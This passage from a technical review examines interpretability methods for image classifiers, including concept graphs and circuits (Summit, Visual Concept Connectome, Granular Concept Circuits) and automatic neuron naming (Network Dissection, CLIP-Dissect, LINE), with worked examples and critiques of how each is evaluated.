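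Each channel in a convolutional layer adds up one contribution from every channel in the layer below, and the software can compute each contribution separately. To find the links, it takes the highest value of each contribution, records the five strongest inputs to every channel, and counts how often each link appears across the class's pictures. It then selects the channels to display using PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a graph by the links between them. A workstation with eight graphics cards produced the graphs for all 1,000 classes in less than a day.

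The graph for tench starts with detectors for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for scales and fish bodies appear only in the sixth of nine layers, and a later feature seems to show hands holding a fish. People rarely hold lionfish, which have venomous spines, and the graph for lionfish has no detectors for people.

These counts measure activity rather than importance. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were highly active whatever the picture showed, including one that responded to the picture's frame. These channels had looked important for many classes until the researchers removed them and reran the analysis. The links have a similar weakness, because Summit can record a strong contribution even where other channels cancel it out. The researchers did not test the links by removing them. They showed Summit to researchers in industry and government, but reported no controlled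 test with users.

### Building a connectome

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses clusters of image regions instead of channels. (A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain.) The software needs about 50 pictures of a class and a list of layers to study, but no concept names.

1. **Cutting.** At the highest chosen layer, the software divides each picture into regions with similar activations. It then divides each region again, using the activations of the next layer down, and continues to the lowest chosen layer. The silhouette score sets the number of regions.
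2. **Running the regions.** It cuts each region out of the photograph, sets everything around it to zero, and runs the result through the network up to the layer that produced the region. Averaging each feature map over its positions turns the region into one vector.
3. **Clustering.** For each layer, k-means sorts the vectors from all the pictures into 25 clusters. The software drops clusters that draw on too few pictures and treats the rest as concepts.
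4. **Linking.** It scores how much each concept contributes to each concept in a later layer.

In VGG-16's graph for tow trucks, for example, a cluster of wheels and a cluster of asphalt both feed a later cluster that Kowal and colleagues describe as "wheel on the road". The software shows example regions for each cluster, and people have to work out what the regions have in common.

INV groups feature maps by position, whereas the Connectome groups regions by what the channels detect in them, so wheels at different positions in different photographs can share a cluster. The Connectome still can't separate the cat's whiskers from the fur beneath them, because it represents a region containing both as a single vector.

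### A link score based on TCAV

TCAV measures how a class's logit responds when a layer's activations move towards a concept. Kowal and colleagues replace the logit with closeness to a later concept. Let $v$ be the earlier concept's activation vector, learned by separating its regions from random pictures, and let $q$ be the centre of the later concept's cluster. If a region $x$ of the later concept has activations $z$ in the earlier layer, and $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers, the sensitivity is

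$$S(x) = -\nabla_z\,\lVert f(z)-q\rVert\cdot v$$

It is positive if moving towards the earlier concept brings the region closer to the later concept's centre. The weight of the link is the share of the later concept's regions, $X_q$, with a positive sensitivity:

$$e=\frac{|\{x\in X_q : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_q|}$$

(The formula in the paper has no minus sign, so a positive value would mean moving away from the centre. That contradicts the explanation beside it. The paper's pseudocode also counts only sensitivities above 1, while its formula counts those above 0.)

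Suppose the earlier layer has two features, wheel and asphalt, and the layers between it and the later layer double the wheel value, so $f(z)=(2z_1, z_2)$. The direction for "wheel" is $v=(1,0)$. The later concept, "wheel on the road", has two regions, and its centre is their average, $(5,5)$.

| Region | Earlier activations | Later activations | Distance to centre | Sensitivity to "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
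| A | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 3/5 × 2 = 1.2 |
| B | (4, 9) | (8, 9) | 5 | −3/5 × 2 = −1.2 |

Increasing the wheel feature moves region A towards the centre and region B past it, so the link's weight is 1/2. But the wheel feature affects both regions equally, and would do so just as reliably if its effect were ten times stronger.

The same problem arises with other numbers. Because the centre is the average of the regions, their differences from it add up to zero. If the layers between the two concepts are linear, the sensitivities also add up to zero when each is multiplied by its region's distance from the centre. The sensitivities therefore can't all be positive, however much the later concept depends on the earlier one. The score can move away from 0.5 because real layers aren't linear, or because the regions are unevenly spread. For example, nine regions just below the centre and one far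 above it could give a score of 0.9.

The reported averages fit this concern. In ResNet50's four-layer graphs, the link weights average 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48 for the first three layers and 0.92 for the last, whose links presumably lead to the class. Those final links use ordinary TCAV, which has no centre to overshoot. Kowal and colleagues attribute the stronger late links to features that are more specific to a class, but the different formula probably explains some of the jump. An average near 0.5 can also come from a mixture of high and low weights, and the researchers keep only links that differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test with 20 sets of random images.

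### Checks on the regions, concepts and links

Filters in later layers have larger receptive fields, so Kowal and colleagues checked whether the Connectome's image regions also grow in later layers. In VGG-16, the average region grew from 3.5% of the picture, at a layer with a 10-pixel receptive field, to 46.8%, at a layer with a 176-pixel one. Regions from an earlier method, ACE, which cuts pictures up by colour, stayed between 2.2% and 2.8%. But the Connectome's software always makes the regions for earlier layers by cutting later regions into smaller pieces, so regions would be larger in later layers even if the cuts were arbitrary. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the result is expected by design.

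They also tested whether the concepts matter to the network. For 50 ImageNet classes, they picked a random concept at each of four layers and pushed the activations away from it:

$$z' = z-\epsilon\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

Increasing $\epsilon$ reduced accuracy faster than pushing along random directions did. This supports the concepts, but random directions are a weak control. The chosen layers in VGG-16 and ResNet50 have no negative activations, so a cluster's centre has no negative values either, and subtracting it weakens many active channels at once. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given activation vector. Concepts from unrelated classes would be a better control.

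For the links, the researchers averaged the weights along every path from a concept to the class. They compared this path strength with the sum of the class logits that the network gave to the concept's regions on their own. The two were positively correlated in VGG-16, in a vision transformer called ViT-b, and in four other networks. (A vision transformer splits a picture into patches and lets each patch draw information from all the others.)

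If those plots combine concepts from different layers, depth alone could produce the correlation. Regions from late layers cover about half the picture, so the network can often recognise the class from them. Late concepts also have shorter paths, so the strong final link raises their average more. With ResNet50's average weights, a concept in the last layer would have a path strength of 0.92, while one in the first would have (0.41 + 0.55 + 0.48 + 0.92)/4 = 0.59. Calculating the correlation within each layer would avoid this problem. Even then, averaging all of a concept's paths would hide a wrong link between one wheel cluster and one road cluster.

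### About twenty concepts, then two

A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics card, and a graph of every layer takes 36 hours. Kowal and colleagues therefore studied four-layer graphs for 50 classes but all-layer graphs for only ten classes in each of three networks: VGG-16, MobileNetv3 and a transformer called MViT. Those thirty all-layer graphs would take about 45 days on one card.

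In the all-layer graphs, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about 30–40% of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the last layer, where they usually separated the object from its background. The branching factor, a measure of how many concepts feed into each later one, also fell, from between 5 and 15 to about two.

A decline from many low-level features to a few class-specific ones is plausible, but the final number may depend on the software's settings. The silhouette score requires at least two groups, so the software must divide every picture into at least two regions at the top layer. Fifty pictures with two regions each would give 100 vectors, or four per cluster on average. The paper's pruning rule requires at least seven pictures per cluster, so only a few large clusters can remain. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number of regions differently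 could give a different graph, but they don't consider this a serious limitation.

They also found that the links into the class varied more in strength in transformers than in convolutional networks. They suggest that transformers distinguish better between important and unimportant concepts, and that this may explain their higher accuracy. The graphs support the difference in variation, but testing the explanation would require an experiment that changes the variation and measures accuracy.

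### A tricycle and a rickshaw

A ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. To investigate, Kowal and colleagues built graphs for both classes, divided the photograph into regions and found the closest concept for each. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood and the background were closest to rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. The network also classified a church as a vault, and the regions around the door matched vault concepts.

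The hood is a plausible cause of the error, but this analysis shows only that it resembles parts of rickshaws. The analysis also uses the graphs' concepts and not the weights of their links. Painting out the hood and running the network again would test whether the hood caused the error.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from one photograph and return several small graphs, which they call circuits. The nodes are channels again. To measure a link, the software sets one channel to zero, runs the next layer and records how far each channel there falls. If channel $i$ has activation $b_i$ before and $b_i'$ after, its sensitivity score is

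$$d_i=\max(0,\,b_i-b_i'),\qquad s_i=\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

In the example used for layer-wise relevance propagation, thin lines contributed 4 of the 5 units of whiskers activation and 1 of the 4 units of fur activation. Silencing thin lines lowers whiskers from 5 to 1 and fur from 4 to 3, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. These scores show how the effect of thin lines is divided between whiskers and fur, whereas a relevance pass measures how much of each later feature came from thin lines.

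Dividing by the total also removes the size of the effect. If the two drops had been 0.04 and 0.01, the scores would still be 0.8 and 0.2. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the later channel depends much on the earlier one.

Kwon and colleagues add a second condition because a channel can affect another that seems to detect something unrelated. They compare the pictures that activate each channel most. If $T_s$ and $T_t$ are these sets for the earlier and later channels, the overlap is

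$$o=\frac{|T_s\cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

With ten pictures in each set and four in common, it is 0.4. The search then works as follows.

1. Find the channels for which this photograph's activation ranks in the top 1% of all pictures. Each of them is the root of a circuit.
2. Silence the root and score every channel in the next layer.
3. Keep the channels whose sensitivity is exceptionally high and whose overlap is above the layer's average. A statistical model of the highest scores sets the sensitivity threshold.
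4. Repeat from each new channel until no further channels qualify.
5. Repeat the search for every root.

A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones the researchers labelled sky, flags and a clock. For a photograph of a peacock, one circuit began with a channel for blue tones and continued through blue scales and textured blue surfaces to blue patterns on decorative objects.

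The overlap condition makes circuits easier to name, but it may also favour chains of similar features like this one. A channel for curved edges may help build a wheel detector even if the ten pictures that activate it most strongly show plates and faces. The search could then drop a real link because the two channels detect different things, although much of what the layers do is combine different features.

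### Switching the circuits off

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet pictures, switched off all the channels in each picture's circuits, and measured the logit. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen channels, and with an equal number of channels from outside the circuits.

| Network | Original logit | Circuits off | Random channels off | Outside channels off |
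|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The average drop was 8.6 for the circuits, 2.4 for random channels and 1.6 for outside channels. (The paper gives 1.74 for the last figure, which doesn't match its own rows.) In three transformers, where the researchers measured accuracy instead, switching off the circuits lowered it from 73.6% to 39.7%, while switching off random channels lowered it only to 72.8%.

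The circuits clearly contain channels that matter for these pictures. But random channels are a weak control, because each root responds unusually strongly to the picture, while silencing a barely active channel changes almost nothing. A better control would silence equally active channels that the search left out.

The test is also a weak check on the links. Kwon and colleagues found that the logit drop stayed broadly the same when they loosened the sensitivity threshold, which lets more connections into the circuits. They suggest that only a small part of the network is active for a given picture and that the rest is redundant. If so, any method that finds the active channels should do well on the test, even if it connects them wrongly.

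Granular Concept Circuits tests links more directly in the last block of ResNet50. Removing links in order of sensitivity lowered performance, and restoring them raised it. An older method that ranks links by gradients gave slightly steeper curves, although removing the links found by Granular Concept Circuits caused a larger drop overall. The sensitivity score, which comes from silencing channels one by one, is therefore informative about links, but it did not rank them better than gradients did.

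Switching off or amplifying individual circuits can also help explain a mistake. A ResNet50 classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit related to soccer balls and doubling the activations of a circuit for black objects each raised the "schipperke" logit most. Unlike the tricycle analysis, this experiment changed the network's activations and measured the effect on the correct class.

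### Thirty-three people

Kwon and colleagues also asked 33 people to judge the circuits. On scales up to 5, the average ratings were 3.65 for relevance to the picture, 4.0 for the diversity of the concepts, and 4.45 for how well circuits represented several pictures at once. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% agreed that the circuits showed more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Connectome did.

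That preference measures plausibility. People can judge whether blue scales seem to belong with blue feathers, but not whether the channels are connected. The overlap condition also selects links that look reasonable. The comparison favours the circuits too, because they describe the photograph the participant sees, while a Connectome summarises a class. Like the survey on INV, the study did not test usefulness.

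### Classes and pictures, clusters and channels

A graph built from the whole tench class can show that hands are common, which a single photograph of a tench in someone's hands cannot establish because it may be unusual. But the graph can mislead anyone who uses it to explain a particular photograph, such as one of a tench lying on grass. A link weight of 0.7 in the Connectome means that the sensitivity was positive for 70% of the later concept's regions, and the region in that photograph may be among the other 30%.

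Granular Concept Circuits explain one picture at a time, but the software can also search for circuits that several pictures share. Kwon and colleagues found a common "wheel" circuit in tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and one for radiating patterns in daisies and peacocks. Each circuit appears in more than one class, so graphs built one class at a time would probably show it as a separate concept in each class.

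Kowal and colleagues prefer clusters to channels because a network can spread one concept over many channels and use one channel for several concepts, as with the watermark channel that also detected a puma's whiskers. Kwon and colleagues object that a cluster does not show which parts of the network hold the concept. A cluster also depends on the pictures and settings that produced it, while a channel is a definite part of the network that anyone can switch off.

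Channels can still mix concepts. A circuit that passes through the watermark channel might represent whiskers in one picture and lettering in another. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that one concept may be split among several circuits and that some strong connections are hard to interpret.

### Named concepts and correlations

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) trace concepts that people named in advance. They labelled handwritten digits with 21 concepts, from strokes such as "vertical" to shapes such as "cornered" and the digits themselves. They then trained a three-layer network to tell even digits from odd ones. An attention module scores how strongly each filter relates to each concept in each picture. When one concept's score at a filter rises and falls with another concept's score at a filter in the next layer, the software draws a pathway between them. One pathway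 leads from vertical strokes and curves to a cornered shape, and then to the digit 7.

The names make these pathways easy to read, but a correlation between two concepts doesn't show that their filters are connected. Because sevens have corners, the scores for "cornered shape" and "digit 7" would both rise on pictures of sevens even if the weight between the two filters were zero. The software also uses the absolute value of the correlation, so a concept that weakens as the other strengthens counts as much as one that strengthens with it.

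Mu and colleagues therefore cut the weights between filters joined by pathways. On the digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after they removed nearly 30% of the network's weights. When they cut only weights without pathways, accuracy was still around 60% after they removed almost 95% of them. This is better evidence than the correlations, although it tests thousands of links together.

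The results were less clear for a network that sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores. Cutting pathways did not produce the steepest fall in accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to 40%. Mu and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing and take it as a sign that they had disrupted the network's reasoning. But the two groups make up 60% and 40% of the pictures, so a broken network that always gave the rarer answer would also score 40%.

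### Cutting a single link

Silencing a channel cannot test a single link, because it cuts all the channel's outgoing links at once. In the thin-lines example, silencing the thin-line channel lowers the "cat" logit by 4.7, through whiskers and fur together. Removing only its contribution to whiskers would test that link, and would lower the logit by 3.2. We can't infer the whisker link's effect from the 4.7 drop alone, because the same drop could occur if thin lines affected the logit only through fur.

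In a simple convolutional network, the software could run this test by taking one channel's contribution to another, which Summit already computes, and subtracting it from the receiving channel before the ReLU. If the logit does not change, the link may still be real, because another channel may supply the same information.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) test individual links, rather than nodes, in vision transformers. The components of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, so the software can change what one component receives from another without changing anything else. It replaces that contribution with its value from a copy of the photograph in which the object has been painted out. If the class's logit hardly changes, the software removes the link permanently and tries the next one. Żukowska and colleagues report graphs that still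 preserve the network's classifications and are up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods.

The logit is still an indirect measure of whether a wheel feature helps build a road-and-wheel feature. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) measure the later feature itself in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. They describe each position in a layer as a combination of a few concepts, remove the earlier concepts in order of estimated importance, and run only the layers up to the later concept. They then record how closely the activations still match it. On 100 pictures in ResNet50, integrated gradients ranked the earlier concepts best of the methods tried. Removing the concepts it ranked highest weakened the later concept fastest, and adding them back restored it fastest. Sometimes the later concept became stronger than it originally was, because they had not yet restored the concepts that weaken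 it.

Nobody has reported this test for the Connectome's links, although it would suit them well. The test's main limitation is that Kim, Han and Kwak run it on approximate activations, rebuilt from the concepts alone. In the layers they list, the error is 37% to 69% of the size of the original activations. A link could therefore pass the test with the rebuilt activations but matter less in the network itself, where the missing part of the activations also feeds the next layer.

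## Network Dissection and later methods: naming features automatically

People still have to name the nodes of a Connectome or a circuit by looking at example pictures, which is slow for a network with thousands of channels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to automate the naming. People label a collection of pictures once, region by region, and software then compares every channel of a network with those labels. (Papers on this subject usually call a channel a "unit" or a "neuron".)

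### Matching channels to labelled regions

The collection, Broden, merges several older datasets and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The software names a channel in four steps.

1. It runs all the pictures through the network and finds the value that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.
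2. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled picture and marks the pixels that reach this value.
3. For each concept, it counts the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divides by the pixels that are marked, labelled or both. With $M(x)$ for the marked area in picture $x$ and $L(x)$ for the labelled area, this intersection over union (IoU) is
$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L(x)|}$$
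4. It names the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

Here is a small case with three pictures of 100 pixels each. (Real marked areas would be much smaller on average.)

| Picture | Marked | Dog | Marked and dog | Marked or dog | Grass | Marked and grass | Marked or grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 48 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 50 | 6 | 50 |
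| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 90 | 8 | 98 |

The IoU is 8/58 = 0.14 for "dog" and 8/98 = 0.08 for "grass". Both pass the threshold, but the software keeps only the top name, so it labels the channel a dog detector even though half of the marked pixels are on grass.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 seems very low, and even the ResNet channels that Bau and colleagues feature on their website have IoUs of only 0.087 to 0.293. These values are low partly because each channel marks just 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, its IoU cannot reach 0.04 even when every marked pixel falls on it, because 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. A common colour might cover that much, and then a channel that marked only pixels of that colour would still not be labelled with it.

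### Colours in the first layer, objects in the last

The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), compares automatic and human names for the channels of AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise scenes. People wrote short descriptions of the channels, and raters decided which descriptions were valid. The next table sorts the channels with valid descriptions by type, apparently using the human descriptions. Its last two columns give the share of names that raters accepted after looking at the 15 pictures that activated each channel most.

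| Layer | Channels described | Colour | Texture | Object | Human names accepted | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colours make up 63% of the described channels in the first layer and 6% in the last, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. Bau and colleagues report the same trend in the automatic names. This is better evidence for the progression from edges to objects than Zeiler and Fergus had, because it counts channels instead of showing selected ones.

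The automatic names are worst in the early layers, for which Broden has few suitable words. The problem also occurs in the fourth layer, where a channel that people had described as "horizontal lines" was automatically named "crosswalk". The acceptance rates leave out every channel without a valid human description, so the 71% applies to about three quarters of the channels in the last layer.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are the right things to name. They replaced the last layer's 256 channels with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of different concepts they could match fell by 80%. In the extended paper, a network with retrained upper layers was about as accurate with the mixtures (51.7%) as with the original channels (51.9%). Channels therefore match nameable concepts much more often than random mixtures do, which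 supports Kwon and colleagues' choice of channels as nodes, although a channel may still have more than one meaning.

### From labelled regions to a list of words

Broden can supply only the names it contains, and adding one means labelling more pixels. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not use a fixed list of names. People write captions for the pictures that most activate certain channels, and a small language model learns from these captions to describe other channels.

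*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses no human labels. It combines CLIP, the image-text model that SemanticLens later used, with a list of the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture in a large unlabelled collection. The software records the channel's average activation on each picture, then selects the word whose scores best match those activations.

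A simple version of the matching rule takes the set $B$ of pictures that activate the channel most and scores each word $t$ by

$$\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t),\qquad p(t\mid B)=\prod_{x\in B}p(t\mid x)$$

The first term raises the score of words that fit all the top pictures, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any picture. Suppose there are two top pictures and $\lambda=1$. CLIP gives "animal" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 on them and 0.1 overall, so its score is log(0.20/0.10) = log 2. It gives "dog" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 on them and 0.02 overall, so "dog" scores log(0.12/0.02) = log 6 and is chosen. Oikarinen and Weng prefer a version in which pictures belong to $B$ to a degree, with no sharp cut-off.

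CLIP-Dissect named all the channels in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. To test its accuracy, Oikarinen and Weng used the output layer, where each unit's correct name is its class. Given the same list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of a scene-recognition network's 267 classes that appear in Broden, and Network Dissection found it for 44%. On another network, MILAN's descriptions of the output units were about as far from the class names as Network Dissection's, and Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's were often too generic.

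Output units are an easy test for CLIP-Dissect because a class name describes a whole picture, and CLIP also works on whole pictures. CLIP-Dissect averages each feature map over its positions, which discards the location information that Network Dissection relied on. If a hidden channel responds to rails, and most pictures of rails also show a train, CLIP-Dissect may well label it "train". Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that the names their method assigns are sometimes more high-level than they should be.

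### LINE: guessing a name and testing it

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is not limited to a fixed list of names. A language model generates possible names for a channel, and an image generator produces pictures to test them. The method needs the channel's activations but not the network's weights or gradients.

1. **Starting list.** The software measures the channel's average activation on 50 real pictures of each ImageNet class. It keeps the five best class names, adds five random ones, and scores all ten again on generated pictures.
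2. **Guess.** A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the names with their scores and proposes a new one.
3. **Pictures.** An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of the proposed concept with varied angles and lighting.
4. **Score.** The network processes these pictures, and the channel's average activation becomes the name's score.
5. **Repeat.** After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best names, which the software scores in the same way. The highest-scoring name wins.

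Zaigrajew and colleagues trace the search for a name for channel 1255 of a ResNet50 trained on scenes. The starting list had "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The first two guesses, "parallel bars" and "flat surface", scored 0.35 and 0.11. The third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, far above everything that followed, including the summary, "table-based exercise", at 0.66.

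The LINE paper reports tests on 100 channels in each of six networks. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a generated picture of the named concept activates the channel more than a random real picture does. The second measure is the correlation, across real pictures, between the channel's activation and a score from SigLIP, another image-text model, for how well the name fits the picture. INVERT, a rival method, chooses among class labels. Describe-and-Dissect captions crops of the pictures that activate a channel most and has a language model summarise the captions.

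| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE's starting list only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

(A software bug lowered Describe-and-Dissect's results on the two transformers.)

LINE's first place on AUC partly reflects how it chooses names. It picks the name whose generated pictures activate the channel most, and the test then measures whether pictures from the same generator activate the channel. Zaigrajew and colleagues address this by switching LINE to another generator, which lowers the AUC only slightly. But the correlation, which involves no generated pictures, is almost the same with and without the language model's guesses, and three quarters of the winning names came from the starting list. The search finds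 concepts that activate the channel more, but it is less clear that they describe its behaviour better.

LINE also kept its average AUC above 0.8 in the earliest layers, although it starts from object names. A high score there may be misleading, since pictures of chain-link fences would activate a channel that detects diagonal edges, even though "fence" would be the wrong name for it.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the named object from real photographs. Without the volcano or the steam train, the matching channels barely activated. The editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other things, so people had to inspect the results.

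### Channels with several meanings

In the weightlifting example, LINE never explained "pool table", which kept the second-highest score. The channel may respond to both weights and pool tables, which would make it polysemantic. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow the strongest lead and neglect the others. A reader can still notice the pool table in the list of scores. Joining the three best names with "and" raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, though some of the combined names were synonyms.

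Compositional explanations, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, use logical formulas such as "(cat AND white) OR dog" to describe channels that respond to several concepts. Like Network Dissection, the original method needed images whose pixels people had labelled. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replace the human labels with a segmentation model that can look for any concept a user types in. The software splits a channel's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, it searches formulas of up to three concepts for the one with the highest IoU.

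On pictures that people had already labelled, the model's labels gave about the same IoU as the human ones, but the two sets of explanations for the strongest activations shared only 56% of their concepts. Many differences were small, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others were clear errors, such as vertical tanks labelled as arcade machines.

Human labels worked less well when they came from pictures unlike those the network was trained on. La Rosa and Gilpin took a network trained to recognise bird species and ran the older method on labelled pictures of ordinary scenes. One channel matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, higher than any of the channels showcased on Bau and colleagues' website, although the network had never needed to recognise pool tables.

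Users can also add concepts after seeing the results. The software had labeled one channel "trade name", so the user added terms for shop windows, and the IoU went up. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that the explanation stays faithful because the software ignores any suggestion that fits worse. But a longer list of concepts also gives the search more chances to find a good match by luck. Measuring the new formula on pictures the search didn't use would show whether the gain is real.

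In the user study, 100 people saw explanations alongside the regions that activated the channel. They rated from 1 to 5 how many of the concepts appeared in those regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision), and seemed useful for the network's task (relevance). The "fixed list" method uses a segmentation model that can recognize only the concepts it was trained on.

| Network | Labels | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
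|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Fixed list | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human, from other pictures | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Fixed list | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The one large advantage is in relevance for birds. La Rosa and Gilpin had prepared the list of bird concepts with the task in mind, so people were likely to find them relevant. The fixed list did better on alignment, probably because "bird" is true of every picture and so is hard to rate low. As in the surveys on INV and on circuits, the ratings measure only plausibility.

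### Judging a name on the strongest pictures

The problem with "bird" affects most human checks of automatic names. Raters usually see the pictures that activate a channel most and say whether the name fits them, as they did for Network Dissection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, which is how often the concept is present when the channel is active. It leaves out weaker activations and pictures that show the concept without activating the channel.

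Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures, of which 400 show animals, 50 of those show dogs, and 15 of the dogs are poodles. A channel switches on for every dog and for nothing else, a little more strongly for poodles. The 15 top pictures are all poodles, so raters would accept "animal", "dog" and "poodle" equally. The correlation between the name and the channel, counting the channel simply as on or off, tells them apart:

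| Name | Fits the top 15 pictures | Correlation over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 0.28 |
| Dog | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poodle | 100% | 0.54 |

The label "animal" is too broad and "poodle" too narrow, but raters can't tell that from the top pictures. They also can't tell whether the channel responds less strongly to something else. If it also responded weakly to mops, no mop would appear in the pictures they see.

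Even a perfect correlation would show only what activates the channel. Achtibat and colleagues found that this can differ from what the network uses the channel for.

### How $108,000 became $720

Measuring the correlation directly means asking people about every picture. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people rate each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 per name. A random sample is cheaper but hardly works for rare concepts. If one picture in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of missing it.

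Their solution is importance sampling. The correlation is an average over pictures, and a few pictures contribute most of it. In the example, the 50 dogs supply 95% of the correlation for "dog". The software therefore favours pictures where the channel is unusually active and SigLIP rates the concept as likely to be present. To correct for this uneven sampling, a picture that is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample counts one tenth as much. This method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

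Mistakes by raters are the other expense. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a lot when a concept is rare. If 1% of pictures show it, and two raters say that a picture does, the odds that they are right are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^2\approx0.45$$

or a probability of only 31%. If SigLIP had already put the chance at 50%, the same two votes would raise it to 98%. Combining votes with SigLIP's estimates in this way cut the number of ratings by roughly another factor of five.

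With both savings, the researchers needed 90 pictures and two raters per name. At 0.4 cents a rating, each name cost 72 cents to check, and 1,000 names cost $720. Without the savings, the same accuracy would have cost an estimated $108,000.

The 1,000 names came from five methods, each applied to 100 channels in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. One method, MAIA, is a language-model agent that can inspect, generate and edit pictures before naming a channel. Another, Linear Explanations, describes a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, fitted to all the channel's activations, though here it could use only one concept.

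| Method | ResNet-50, votes alone | Transformer, votes alone | Average, including SigLIP-aided scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that Linear Explanations is clearly the best method. The winning version learns from SigLIP, which they also used to help choose the pictures and interpret the votes, so the scores based on votes alone are a fairer comparison. On those scores, it still leads the next method, but only by 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018 for each score. Members of the same research group also developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Describe-and-Dissect scored badly, which is some reassurance that the evaluation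 did not favor the group's own methods.

The methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to names that fit only the pictures that activate a channel most strongly, and to uneven quality. All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in a channel's activity. Rating errors probably explain some of the weakness, but one short name seems to leave out most of what a typical channel does. In an automated test on the transformer, letting Linear Explanations use about two concepts per channel instead of one raised its correlation from 0.30 to 0.35.

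### Language models in place of the players

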